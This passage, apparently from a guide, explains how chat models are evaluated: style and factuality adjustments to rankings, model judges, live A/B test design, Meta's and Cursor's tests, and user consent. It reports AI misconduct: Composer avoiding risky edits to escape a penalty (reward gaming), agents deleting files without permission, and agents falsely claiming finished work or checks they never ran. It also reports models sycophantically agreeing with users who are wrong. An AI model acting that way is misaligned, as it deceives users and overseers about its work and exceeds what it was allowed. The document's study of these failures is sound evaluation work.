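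The correction changed some models' ranks substantially. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed the same. When Arena later added emoji and tone to the correction, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Scale AI also controls for loading time because its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to appear. The company suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, from second place to seventh.

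### When style is part of the answer

The main objection to style control is that good presentation is part of a good answer. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a table makes it easier to compare three phones. The engineers also made B's explanations fuller on purpose. If students learn more from the fuller explanations, holding length equal removes the improvement the company wanted to measure.

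The regression can't separate the effect of useful explanation from that of padding. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational, and that an answer that works through its reasoning, for example, may be both longer and better as a result. It planned randomized trials to address this. The company can run a small randomized trial by having an editor shorten some of B's answers without removing any facts or steps, then having evaluators compare the two versions. If evaluators prefer the longer version, they are responding to its length or wording rather than to extra information.

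The correction also applies the average voter's taste to everyone. It would take a little credit away from an answer with a table, even though many users would have preferred no table.

The company should therefore report both figures. The 53% is the better estimate of how often users would choose B as it is, but the 49% suggests they may be choosing it for its length. Neither figure measures whether B's answers are true.

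### Arena's factuality adjustment

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched an optional version of its ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. Arena describes this as a more direct way to deal with the worry behind style control, which is that attractive presentation hides errors. The process has four steps:

1. Arena picks battles at random and splits each answer into separate claims. It keeps only those that someone could check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but an opinion about the president's performance doesn't.
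2. AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels.
3. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the battle on facts, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.
4. A version of the Bradley-Terry model combines these results with the human votes, giving the facts a weight of 25%.

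If only one answer makes checkable claims, the battle is a tie on facts when those claims are true overall, and that answer loses when they are false overall. If neither answer makes any, only the human vote counts. A model can avoid losing on facts by saying nothing checkable, but it will probably lose the human vote.

Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles on its text and search leaderboards. In text battles, about 87% of claims were true. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate on average, so the fact checks provided information that the votes did not.

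Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Newer models were not always more accurate than older ones. The Gemini 2.5 models were still the most accurate in Google's series, and Grok 4.1 was much less accurate than Grok 4. These results describe the models of July 2026 and may not hold for the Gemini 4 models that led the ranking in November.

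The choice of 25% is a judgement about how much accuracy should count. Arena calls its checking "very pedantic" in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) and explains why it doesn't give facts all the weight. If only facts counted, an answer with nine true claims out of ten would lose to an answer with a single true claim, although most people would find the first more helpful.

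Averaging also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong dose of medicine counts no more than a wrong publication date in the same answer. The method doesn't penalize an answer for leaving out an important warning, and it can't judge advice that contains no checkable facts. For example, a reply that praises someone for quitting a steady job to trade shares could get a perfect score.

### What other remedies leave uncorrected

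**Filtering by length** means counting only pairs in which the two answers are about equally long. It is easy to explain and needs no regression. But if 300 of 2,000 comparisons remain, the margin of error grows from about 2 points to nearly 6. The remaining prompts are also unusual, because B writes more than A whenever a prompt calls for explanation. The filter would therefore discard many of the cases where B differs most from A. It also doesn't correct for formatting, confidence or flattery in the pairs it keeps.

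**Giving evaluators sources** works only if they have time to use them. Wen's evaluators had three minutes and were given the passage that contained the answer, but it was typically about 5,000 tokens long, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed. Hosking's crowdworkers could search the web but still missed most of the errors. The company could instead show evaluators the sentence that supports or contradicts a claim, but someone has to find it first.

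A cheaper measure is to ask evaluators about errors before asking for an overall judgement. Hosking and colleagues found that evaluators who were asked in this order gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely. The company already has half of its evaluators answer the detailed questions first, so it can check whether B does worse with that half than with the other. Asking about errors first can't help with errors that evaluators don't spot.

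Experts know where mistakes are likely, but they need time to find them. The students in Wen's experiment knew how to program, could run tests and earned more for being right. They still misjudged 45.7% of the programs the model wrote after training, up from 31.3% before it. Expertise in medicine or law may not stop people from enjoying agreement either. In Cheng's experiments, the effects of sycophancy held across the traits the researchers measured, such as demographics, personality and familiarity with AI.

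**A separate test for sycophancy** doesn't depend on what people like. Cheng's team gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum, all by people whom its readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The team proposes that regulators could require such audits before release. A developer can also combine these tests with user studies. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) scored four chatbot personas on sycophancy benchmarks and studied how users saw them.

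Such a test reflects the values of whoever supplied the verdicts, in this case mostly the readers of one English-language forum. A model could also get a perfect score by criticizing everyone, so the test needs cases in which the user is right. Using another language model to do the scoring adds that model's own biases. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

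The company runs A and B on 400 disputes in which the user was wrong and 400 in which the user was right (the results are invented). When the user is right, A agrees in 90% of cases and B in 92%. When the user is wrong, A agrees in 30% and B in 39%. B's warmer tone has come with more agreement, mostly when the user is wrong.

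## Running an A/B test on live users

A live test requires the company's own users, and it can't buy more of them. Testing B against A will take about 300,000 of its one million weekly users, so it can run at most three tests of that size at once if nobody takes part in two. Its engineers can write a dozen variants of B's tone in an afternoon, so the company needs a cheap way to choose which ones to test live. The cheapest is to have another language model evaluate them in place of users.

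### When a model can stand in for people

A model can stand in for live users by predicting what they would do, such as whether they would click on a headline or come back next week. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, published in August 2026, sets out two conditions for relying on such predictions. The theory comes from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a quick laboratory marker instead of waiting for the clinical result.

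Surrogacy means that the prediction captures everything about a change that affects users' behaviour. If it holds, a company that already knows the prediction and the user's background learns nothing more about what the user did by finding out which version they had. Surrogacy fails if, for example, version B is slower and the wait affects what users do, but the prediction is based only on the text of B's replies.

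Comparability means that predictions relate to people's behaviour in the new test as they did in earlier ones. The developer has to learn this relationship from past tests on people, which is called calibration. A calibration learned from tests of longer answers may be wrong for tests of a warmer tone.

If both conditions hold, calibrated predictions give the true average effect on people, even when the raw predictions are on the wrong scale. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) proves this and tries it on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of A/B tests of news headlines. GPT-4o mini predicted how often people would click on each headline, and its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the effect measured in the live tests. A straight-line calibration still missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors, while more flexible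 machine-learning methods came within sampling error of it. Averaging several predictions for the same user also helps, because randomness in a single prediction pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

Headlines are close to an ideal case because they are short and readers either click or don't. Spotify's researchers also point out that a developer can check the two conditions on past tests but not for a change it hasn't yet tried on people. The method is therefore least reliable for new kinds of change, where it would save the most.

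A learned relationship can go out of date quickly, as happened with one of Meta's reward models. Nie and colleagues trained it on choices evaluators made up to September 2024. It correctly predicted 72.5% of the choices in the September batch of saved conversations, but only 55.8% in the November batch. For conversations that evaluators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.0%, which is no better than chance.

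*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared models with human participants in the same experiment, analysing both sets of answers in the same way. It reports that some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. The models' answers may be enough to discard a weak idea, but a developer can't use them to estimate how many more people will come back.

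### Releasing a version on automatic scores alone

Developers use models to judge answers more often than to simulate users. A judge can agree with people about individual answers and still be a poor guide to which changes to release. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that a developer needs a record of how much each past change gained on the automatic test and with live users. If gains on the automatic test have predicted gains with live users, the developer can release some new changes without a live test, drop others, and run live tests on the rest.

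Schultzberg illustrates the rule with an invented customer-support agent. The average past change raised the automatic score by 0.5 percentage points and the share of problems solved by 0.05 points. True gains on the automatic test explain 60% of the variation in live gains. After allowing for noise in the automatic test, the prediction for a new change is

predicted live gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (automatic gain − 0.5)

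A change that gains 2.94 points on the automatic test has a predicted live gain of 0.28 points. The true live gain varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points, so there is a 10% chance that the change does nothing or makes things worse. If the developer accepts that risk, it can skip the live test and release any change that gains more than 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, it can drop any change that loses more than 3.02 points. About 14% of changes gain enough to release and 6% lose enough to drop. The other 80% still need a live test, even though the automatic test in this example predicts live results fairly well.

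Schultzberg found a weaker relationship in 183 headline tests from the Upworthy archive. GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and these ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. To be released without a live test, a headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale, so none could qualify. Persson and colleagues had more success with the same archive and model, but they asked the model to predict clicks and estimated an overall effect rather than deciding on each headline separately.

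A judge can also reverse the result if its error rates differ between the two versions. Suppose 63% of the old version's answers and 65% of the new version's are good, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from either. It passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, because their style is unfamiliar. Overall, it will pass 58.55% of the old answers and 58.30% of the new ones. An improvement of 2 points then looks like a loss of 0.25 points, and running more prompts makes the wrong result look more certain.

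The same judge can give different scores on different days. Saberidokht, in *From weeks to a day*, reports that judge scores at Airbnb drifted by about 1% between runs on identical data, when the real gains were only 1% to 3%. Airbnb now stores each score and reuses it whenever the same answer recurs, which makes runs comparable, though the stored score may still be wrong. Saberidokht also advises against releasing a version because of a difference that reverses when another model judges.

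A developer that relies on such a rule no longer learns how the changes it releases untested would have done in a live test, so it won't notice if the judge's scores stop predicting users' behaviour. Schultzberg's remedy is to send a random share of those changes to live tests anyway.

Some developers screen new features by testing them on their own staff first. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic explains that new features for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, go first to employees and some early customers. Anthropic releases a feature to the public only if it reaches a set number of active users and a set level of retention. This check is demanding because busy engineers soon stop using a feature that gets in their way, but it isn't a randomized test, and Anthropic's engineers are not typical users.

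The company in the running example has too short a record of past releases to calculate a threshold like Schultzberg's. It uses two different model judges only to discard variants of B that both judges rate clearly below A, and it tests B itself on live users.

### Setting up the test

Before the test starts, the company writes down what it will measure, for how long and in which users. Its main metric is weekly return, the share of users who send a message between 7 and 13 days after entering the test. This doesn't measure whether coming back more often is good for people. Choosing one main metric in advance matters because chance alone will produce some differences. If the company compared two identical versions on 20 unrelated measures, it would find at least one "significant" difference 64% of the time.

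People enter the test during the first week, and the company needs 13 more days to see whether the last of them return, so the test lasts about three weeks. Enrolling people over a full week avoids over-representing those who use the assistant only at work or only at weekends.

The company assigns a version to each user rather than to each message. If each message went to a random version, the same conversation would switch between a reserved and a warm assistant, and nobody could tell which version had brought the user back. A computer turns the user's ID and the name of the test into a random-looking number that determines the user's group. Each user gets the same version throughout a test, and a new test name reshuffles everyone for the next one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for an AI search tool on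 RedNote, a Chinese social platform.

Many users assigned to a version won't open the assistant during the test. Including them would dilute any difference, so the company logs when each user is first exposed to their version and analyses only the exposed users. It records exposure when the user sends a first message, because the point must be the same in both groups and come before the versions can affect anything. If it waited until the reply had finished loading, and B was slower, impatient users would drop out of B's records but stay in A's.

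Counting the users in each group can reveal mistakes like this. If the company planned equal groups, random assignment would produce a split as uneven as 151,000 to 149,000 only about once in 4,000 tests. Such a split probably comes from a fault in the assignment or the log, which the company should find before looking at any other result. The company can also rehearse the whole procedure by giving both groups version A. Any large difference between the groups must then come from the test itself.

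To measure speed, Microsoft recommends tracking the time to the first word of a reply at several percentiles, because an average can hide a minority of very slow replies. It also counts the errors users get when the system is overloaded. If B ran on a few new servers and A on a large, well-tuned set, the test would partly measure the difference between the servers.

The company therefore gives both versions the same kind of hardware, keeps the load similar, and sets the same message limits for both groups. If limits depended on computing cost, B's longer replies would use up its users' allowance sooner. The company doesn't shorten B's replies to match A's, because fuller explanations are part of what it is testing. It reports the extra cost separately, along with limits on how far other measures may worsen.

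### How many users are enough

Suppose 40.0% of version A's users return, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40.4%. That would mean 4,000 more returning users for every million. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

n = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the current return rate and d is the difference to detect. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the same constants as for paid comparisons and the 2 accounts for uncertainty in both groups' rates. With p = 0.40 and d = 0.004, each group needs about 235,000 users, nearly half of everyone who uses the assistant in a week.

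The company can reduce the number of users it needs by taking each user's past behaviour into account. Someone who opened the assistant every day last month will probably return whichever version they get, and someone who opened it once probably won't. Subtracting the part of each result that past behaviour predicts removes much of the variation unrelated to A or B. If past behaviour has a correlation of 0.6 with weekly return, this removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variance, so the company needs 64% as many users, or about 150,000 per group.

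The past behaviour has to be recorded before the test starts, because the version a user sees could affect anything they do later. New users have no history, so the adjustment doesn't help with them.

Meta and RedNote typically give each group 10% of their traffic. For this company, that would be 100,000 users per group, and the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be about 0.5 points even after the adjustment. RedNote's search tool has far more traffic. Wu and colleagues report that their new model raised the share of answers that users properly read by 1.03%, with a 95% interval that was typically within 0.1 percentage points of the estimate, and that 2.81% fewer searches led to another attempt. The drop in repeat attempts suggests that people weren't reading longer out of confusion, because confused users would probably have searched again.

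### Stopping early

Checking a live test's figures every day and stopping as soon as B is ahead makes a false winner much more likely, as it does with paid comparisons. The company could instead plan one early check, when half the users have completed their 13 days. It would stop then only if the difference was at least 2.80 standard errors, and would use a limit of 1.98 at the end instead of the usual 1.96. Together, the two checks keep the risk of a false result at 5%.

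Stopping a test early also exaggerates the gain. Halfway through, the standard error is about 0.20 points, so B can win early only if its measured lead is at least 0.57 points. If the true gain is 0.4 points, every early win overstates it by more than 40%. A company that adds up the gains from several tests it stopped early will overestimate its growth.

The company starts with 1% of users in each group for a day to catch obvious faults. Staff can stop the test at any time for safety reasons, because waiting two more weeks for a precise estimate would be irresponsible if B started crashing or giving dangerous answers.

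### Effects that fade or grow

People may use a new version more at first because it is new. Microsoft uses retention measures to detect this novelty effect. Conversely, someone who has learned to get short answers from A may find B annoying for a week and then adjust.

Comparing the groups by the number of days since each user entered the test, instead of by calendar date, shows how the difference between them changes. Suppose B's users send 6% more messages on their first day, 3% more on the seventh and 1% more on the fourteenth. The two-week average would hide this decline. The company has to include everyone who entered the test, even those who stopped using the assistant. If B drove away users who disliked it, counting only those still active on day fourteen would make B look more popular than it was.

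New users never got used to A, so their results can help separate dislike of change from dislike of B. To measure longer-term effects, the company can release B but leave a small random group on A for two or three months. One reason to keep the group small is that those users have to wait for the improvement if B is better.

### Averages that change for the wrong reason

Many usage measures are ratios, such as messages per active user. A version can change a ratio by affecting who gets counted. Suppose versions A and B are each given to 10,000 people. In the second week, 4,000 of A's users come back and send 20 messages each. B also has 4,000 similar users come back and send 20 messages each, plus 400 occasional users who send five each. B therefore averages about 18.6 messages per active user, compared with 20 for A.

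Messages per active user fall from 20 to 18.6, a drop of 7%, although nobody is sending fewer messages. The correct average divides by all 10,000 people, and it rises from 8.0 to 8.2. Dividing by active users alone can also make a version look better than it is, because driving away occasional users raises the average of those who remain.

Measures such as messages per conversation will also look too precise if the company treats every conversation as separate evidence, as happened with evaluators who judged many pairs. The company assigned users, rather than conversations, to the test groups, and a few users may have hundreds of conversations each. It therefore totals each user's conversations and messages, then calculates the uncertainty from the differences between users.

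### Memory and earlier conversations

In most software tests, the version a user tries first has little effect on the next one. With a chat assistant it could have more, because the assistant reads its own earlier replies and may keep notes about the user. If someone used B for a week and then moved to A, A would be working from B's replies and notes. Each user should therefore keep one version throughout, even though giving each person both versions in turn would normally require far fewer users.

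The same problem occurs at the start of a test, when people return to conversations they began with A. Language models tend to copy the style of earlier replies. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text given to their reward model so that it couldn't reward them, but the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply during training. They concluded that the chat model was copying emojis from the conversation history. B may therefore sound more like A in an old conversation, and the test would understate the difference between them. To avoid this, the company starts everyone in both groups with a new conversation.

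The software that manages the conversation history can matter as much as the model. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's account of a change it made on 26 March. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, so that idle sessions would resume faster. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, and the tool began to seem forgetful and repetitive even though the model had not changed. If a bug like this affected only one group in an A/B test, the developer could easily blame the model.

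People can also share conversation history. If two colleagues use the same project and one is assigned version A while the other is assigned version B, both read replies from both versions. The company should give everyone on a team the same version and use the team as the unit of analysis. The test then needs more users, because people on the same team tend to behave alike.

### Meta's tests of its AI characters

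Nie and colleagues published an unusually complete record of live tests. Meta opened its AI characters to the public in July 2024 and released eight new versions of the model over the next eight months. It tested each version against the previous one for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

Two measures of engagement decided the result:

- **Breadth** is how regularly people use the product. Meta takes the share of days in the week on which each user was active and averages it over everyone in the group.
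- **Depth** is how much people use it when they use it at all. Meta divides the group's total activity, such as messages sent, by the number of users with any activity.

Meta reports each result as a lift, the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeds the old one's. If people were active on 10% of days with the old version, a lift of 8.8% would mean 10.88% of days with the new one. Lift is based on the ratio of two averages, both of which are uncertain, so Meta uses Fieller's theorem to calculate a confidence interval, which can extend further on one side of the estimate than the other.

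The table shows the results with their 95% intervals. The last two columns show how often Meta's reward model preferred the new version's replies before release, on prompts from users and on prompts from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth lift (%) | Depth lift (%) | Reward-model win rate, user prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Aug 2024) | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
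| 9 (Sep) | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (Sep) | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (Oct) | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (Nov) | 0.05 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (Jan 2025) | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (Feb) | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
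| 15 (Mar) | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta's figures show that six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, although Meta reports seven in its summary. The estimate for breadth was positive in every version except 8, and the estimate for depth was positive in every version except 12. In four of the six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14), both intervals lie entirely above zero.

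Version 12 is the most useful case for anyone who wants to replace live tests with a reward model. It had the highest win rate on user prompts, 70.7%, yet depth fell by 2.9% when real people used it. Breadth hardly changed, so an influx of occasional users probably doesn't explain the fall. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model too far towards replies the reward model scored highly, including kinds of reply it scored unreliably.

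Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign and aims for about 60%. The table only weakly supports the 65% limit, because versions 11 and 14 also exceeded it on user prompts and were among the most successful releases. Version 12 stood out because its win rates on user and internal prompts differed by 27 points. On internal prompts, the reward model rated the old version higher. Nie and colleagues also list this kind of disagreement as a warning sign, and it looks like the better one, although a single failure is not enough to establish either rule.

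Schultzberg recommends checking whether automatic gains have predicted live ones, and the table also allows a rough version of that check. Across the eight releases, the correlation between the win rate on user prompts and the live lift is about 0.5 for breadth and 0.1 for depth. Eight releases are far too few for a precise estimate, and they exclude candidates that Meta rejected earlier. Still, a developer with this record would have no good reason to skip the live test.

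Live tests also don't easily show why a version did better. Version 9 added image generation on request, and Meta credits that feature with a 1.7% increase in breadth, about as much as the whole release gained. To separate causes, Meta ran further tests that changed one thing at a time. One test compared two models trained from the same starting point, one on recent user prompts and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

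The seven-day tests can't show whether version 11's 18.2% gain in depth lasted into a second month, which matters for a product built around continuing relationships with characters. Multiplying the eight breadth results suggests a total gain of about 21%, but Meta reports no direct test of version 15 against the model it launched with. Meta also says the growth in engagement over the period was not entirely due to the models.

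### A coding assistant that changes every few hours

Coding assistants have a more concrete measure of success, because the company can see whether the user keeps the code. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has published a live test of its model Composer 1.5. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% faster.

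The increase in speed makes the other results harder to interpret. Some users may have complained less because they spent less time waiting. Cursor doesn't give the length of the test, the number of users or any confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much of a 2% or 3% change might be due to chance.

Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. An A/B test of whether users return each week is much too slow for this schedule, since it would still be running about a hundred versions later. Cursor runs automatic tests on each version before release and relies on monitoring to catch problems that those tests miss.

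Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing. It learned to ask clarifying questions whenever an edit was risky. Jackson and colleagues say that editing would have fallen sharply if they had not noticed and changed the reward. A live test that counted only the share of edits users kept could have shown an improvement, because the model would have been attempting fewer difficult edits. Such a test also has to report the number of edits or, better still, the number of finished tasks.

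### Consent and disclosure

Unlike paid evaluators, people in a live test usually don't know they are comparing models. They have agreed only to the terms of service, which commonly let the company change its features and analyse how people use them.

The law often lets a company run an A/B test without asking users for consent. In the United States, federal rules on informed consent and ethical review cover research that federal agencies conduct or support. They usually don't apply to a company that tests its own product with its own money, although consumer-protection law still forbids deceiving users. The European Union's data-protection law requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell users clearly why they are using it. That basis can be consent, but it can also be the company's "legitimate interests", in which case users have a right to object.

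A legal experiment can still make people angry. In 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether emotions spread between them, and the results caused an outcry when they were published in 2014. Michelle Meyer and colleagues later ran 16 studies on how people judge experiments. Participants often called it inappropriate to test two policies against each other, even when they would have accepted giving either one to everyone. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn disagreed that people dislike experiments as such. In their six studies, people found a corporate experiment no worse than the worst policy in it. On either view, a test is much harder to defend if it includes a version that the company wouldn't be willing to give to everyone.

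In *Please do not A/B test my workflow*, ramoz (2026) objected in March 2026 to an undisclosed test of Claude Code that affected its plan mode, in which the tool proposes a plan before changing any code. One reader replied that A/B testing isn't wrong in itself, but that greatly reducing a tool's effectiveness for some users is unacceptable. Another raised the problem of reproducibility. People build work habits and procedures around an assistant, and a hidden change can make these fail for no visible reason. A business measuring whether the assistant helps its staff also can't interpret the results if some staff unknowingly have a different version.

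A month later, Anthropic's public pages led some readers to think Claude Code might now cost $100 a month. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, quotes an Anthropic employee who said the change was a test on 2% of new sign-ups. Anthropic had updated the public pages by mistake and changed them back. The test concerned access and price rather than a model, but it shows how disclosure can interfere with a test's design. Once everyone could see the new offer, people outside the test were reacting to it too, so they were no longer a clean control group.

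Keeping tests secret also makes ordinary faults harder to diagnose. The forgetful sessions in Claude Code were caused by a bug, not an experiment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. When users know that undisclosed tests take place, neither they nor support staff can tell whether a worse answer comes from a test, a bug or the user's own prompt.

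The company in the running example has to be particularly careful because it already knows that B agrees more often than A with users who are wrong, and the people who get B will bear that risk without having chosen it. It excludes users under 18 and business customers who have asked for a fixed version. The company tells users in an app notice that it is comparing two versions over the next three weeks, but not which one they have, so the test stays mostly blind. Users can look up their version after the test ends.

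Anyone can opt out before the computer assigns the groups. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the result then applies only to users who were willing to take part. People should also be able to leave after assignment, but this could bias the result if more of them leave B than A. The company therefore keeps recording whether they return, unless they object to that too.

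## Checking whether users' reactions reflect what is good for them

If more of B's users than A's come back, the live test will show that B caused the difference, but not why they returned. A student may come back because yesterday's explanation worked, or because it didn't and the homework is still due. Other reactions are just as ambiguous:

| Reaction | How it can mean the answer served the user | How it can mean the opposite |
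|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | It solved the problem | It flattered them, or they haven't found the mistake yet |
| Thumbs down | It was correct but unwelcome | It was wrong |
| Asking for another answer | They liked the first poem and want a second | The first answer was useless |
| Continuing the chat | The answer raised a new question | They are still trying to get the first one answered |
| Keeping an edit | The text or code was right | They didn't check it |
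| Returning next week | The help worked | It failed, or they feel unable to cope without it |

Combining reactions resolves some of this ambiguity. A user who asks for a second answer and copies it was probably happier than one who asks for four answers and then leaves. But no combination of reactions will reveal a mistake the user hasn't noticed.

### Who leaves feedback

Few people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so a version can improve its approval rate by changing who clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that versions A and B each satisfy users in 80,000 of 100,000 conversations. With A, 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 4% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. That gives 1,600 thumbs-up and 800 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 67%. B has a friendlier manner, which leads 3% of satisfied users to click thumbs-up, while the number of thumbs-down stays the same. B's approval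 rate is therefore 75%, although it satisfied no more users than A.

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five user reactions to a reply from Meta's AI characters: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down or writing a comment. Only the models for continuing and for thumbs-up were reliable enough for selecting training data. These two models help rank candidate replies to the same prompt so that Meta can train on the better ones.

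Meta decided against using even these two as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and click it when they got a concrete answer, so the thumbs-up model scored wordy replies higher than questions. Many clicks also came at the end of a conversation, among thank-yous and good-nights, so the model learned to score flattery highly. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could predict a reaction by recognizing the type of conversation. It could also infer the user's mood from earlier messages instead of judging the latest reply.

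In a small check, the two models largely agreed with Meta's main reward model about which versions were better. Their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, even though version 12 was the one that reduced how much people used the product. Agreement between predictors is weak evidence that any of them is right, because they can share the same fault.

### Agent Arena

Arena's ranking of agents combines several user reactions with data that doesn't come from users. A user gives an agent a job, such as building a website, and Arena randomly chooses the orchestrator, the model that runs the agent and decides which tools to use. Arena doesn't reveal the model's name even after the user gives feedback. The user sees only one agent and can't vote between two answers, so the score has to come from the session itself.

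When the ranking launched in June 2026, Arena used five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's final click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaint.
- **Steerability:** whether the agent's fix satisfied a user who had corrected it.
- **Bash recovery:** how many more commands the agent needed after its own mistake made one fail. (Bash is a program that runs typed commands.)
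- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

Because Arena assigns models at random, each one gets roughly its share of impossible jobs and of users who praise everything. For each signal, Arena estimates how much better a model does than the average model:

τ(t) = [Σ wᵢYᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, over sessions with model t] − [Σ wᵢYᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ, over all sessions]

wᵢ = q(Tᵢ) ÷ pᵢ(Tᵢ)

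Here Yᵢ is the outcome of session i, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Tᵢ is the model that ran it. Arena would assign that model to that session with probability pᵢ. The model's probability in the hypothetical population that Arena wants to describe is q, which Arena typically sets to the same value for every model. The weight wᵢ is therefore smaller when the session's model was more likely to be chosen.

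Suppose Arena sends half its sessions to model X and a quarter each to Y and Z, and they succeed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time (invented numbers). The plain average over sessions is 52.5%, which is too high because X ran so many of them. Weighting X's sessions by 0.67 and the others by 1.33 brings the average to 50%, so X's effect is +10 points instead of +7.5. The weights also help if Arena changes a model's share from week to week while the jobs get harder or easier. Another weight favours recent sessions.

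Arena then averages the effects across the signals and calls the result "net improvement". On 13 August, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 (High) a score of +12.19% and GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) +10.86%, based on about 1.79 million sessions with 49 models. The score mixes approval clicks with other measures, so +12.19% doesn't mean that 12% more jobs succeeded. It also depends on which models are included, because adding a strong model raises the average and lowers the other models' scores.

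Two of the original signals had a flaw that random assignment couldn't fix. Steerability counted only tasks in which the user had corrected the agent, and how often that happened depended on the agent. Suppose users correct agent P in 10 of 100 tasks and it fixes 5 of the mistakes, while they correct agent Q in 40 of 100 and it fixes 28. Q scores 70% and P scores 50%, even though Q leaves 12 mistakes unfixed and P leaves 5. On 30 September, Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, so that an agent gets credit for being right the first time. On 12 October, it made a similar change to the Bash signal, which had ignored sessions without errors. The new version, Bash reliability, counts failures per command, and a language model judges whether the agent caused them.

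As of 18 November 2026, Arena's revised index gives equal weight to four signals: task completion (formerly "confirmed success"), praise versus complaint, steerability and Bash reliability. It no longer counts invented tools. Three of the four signals come from users' reactions, compared with three of five previously, so the index depends more on people noticing when something is wrong.

Users don't always notice when an agent hasn't finished its work. Arena found that agents sometimes leave out part of a job and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may click "approve". In October, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index to detect failures of this kind. It covers unauthorized actions, instructions falsely attributed to the user, and false claims to have finished. Across 90,000 sessions with 27 models, Arena found that even leading models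 sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run.

Arena's system also poses a small threat to random assignment, because it may switch to another model if a reply is likely to fail and break the session. To keep the comparison fair, Arena would have to count such a session against the model it assigned first. Otherwise, an unreliable model would get credit for its replacement's replies.

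### Companionship and wellbeing

To learn whether a reaction is associated with a benefit, researchers have to measure the benefit separately. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The team used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

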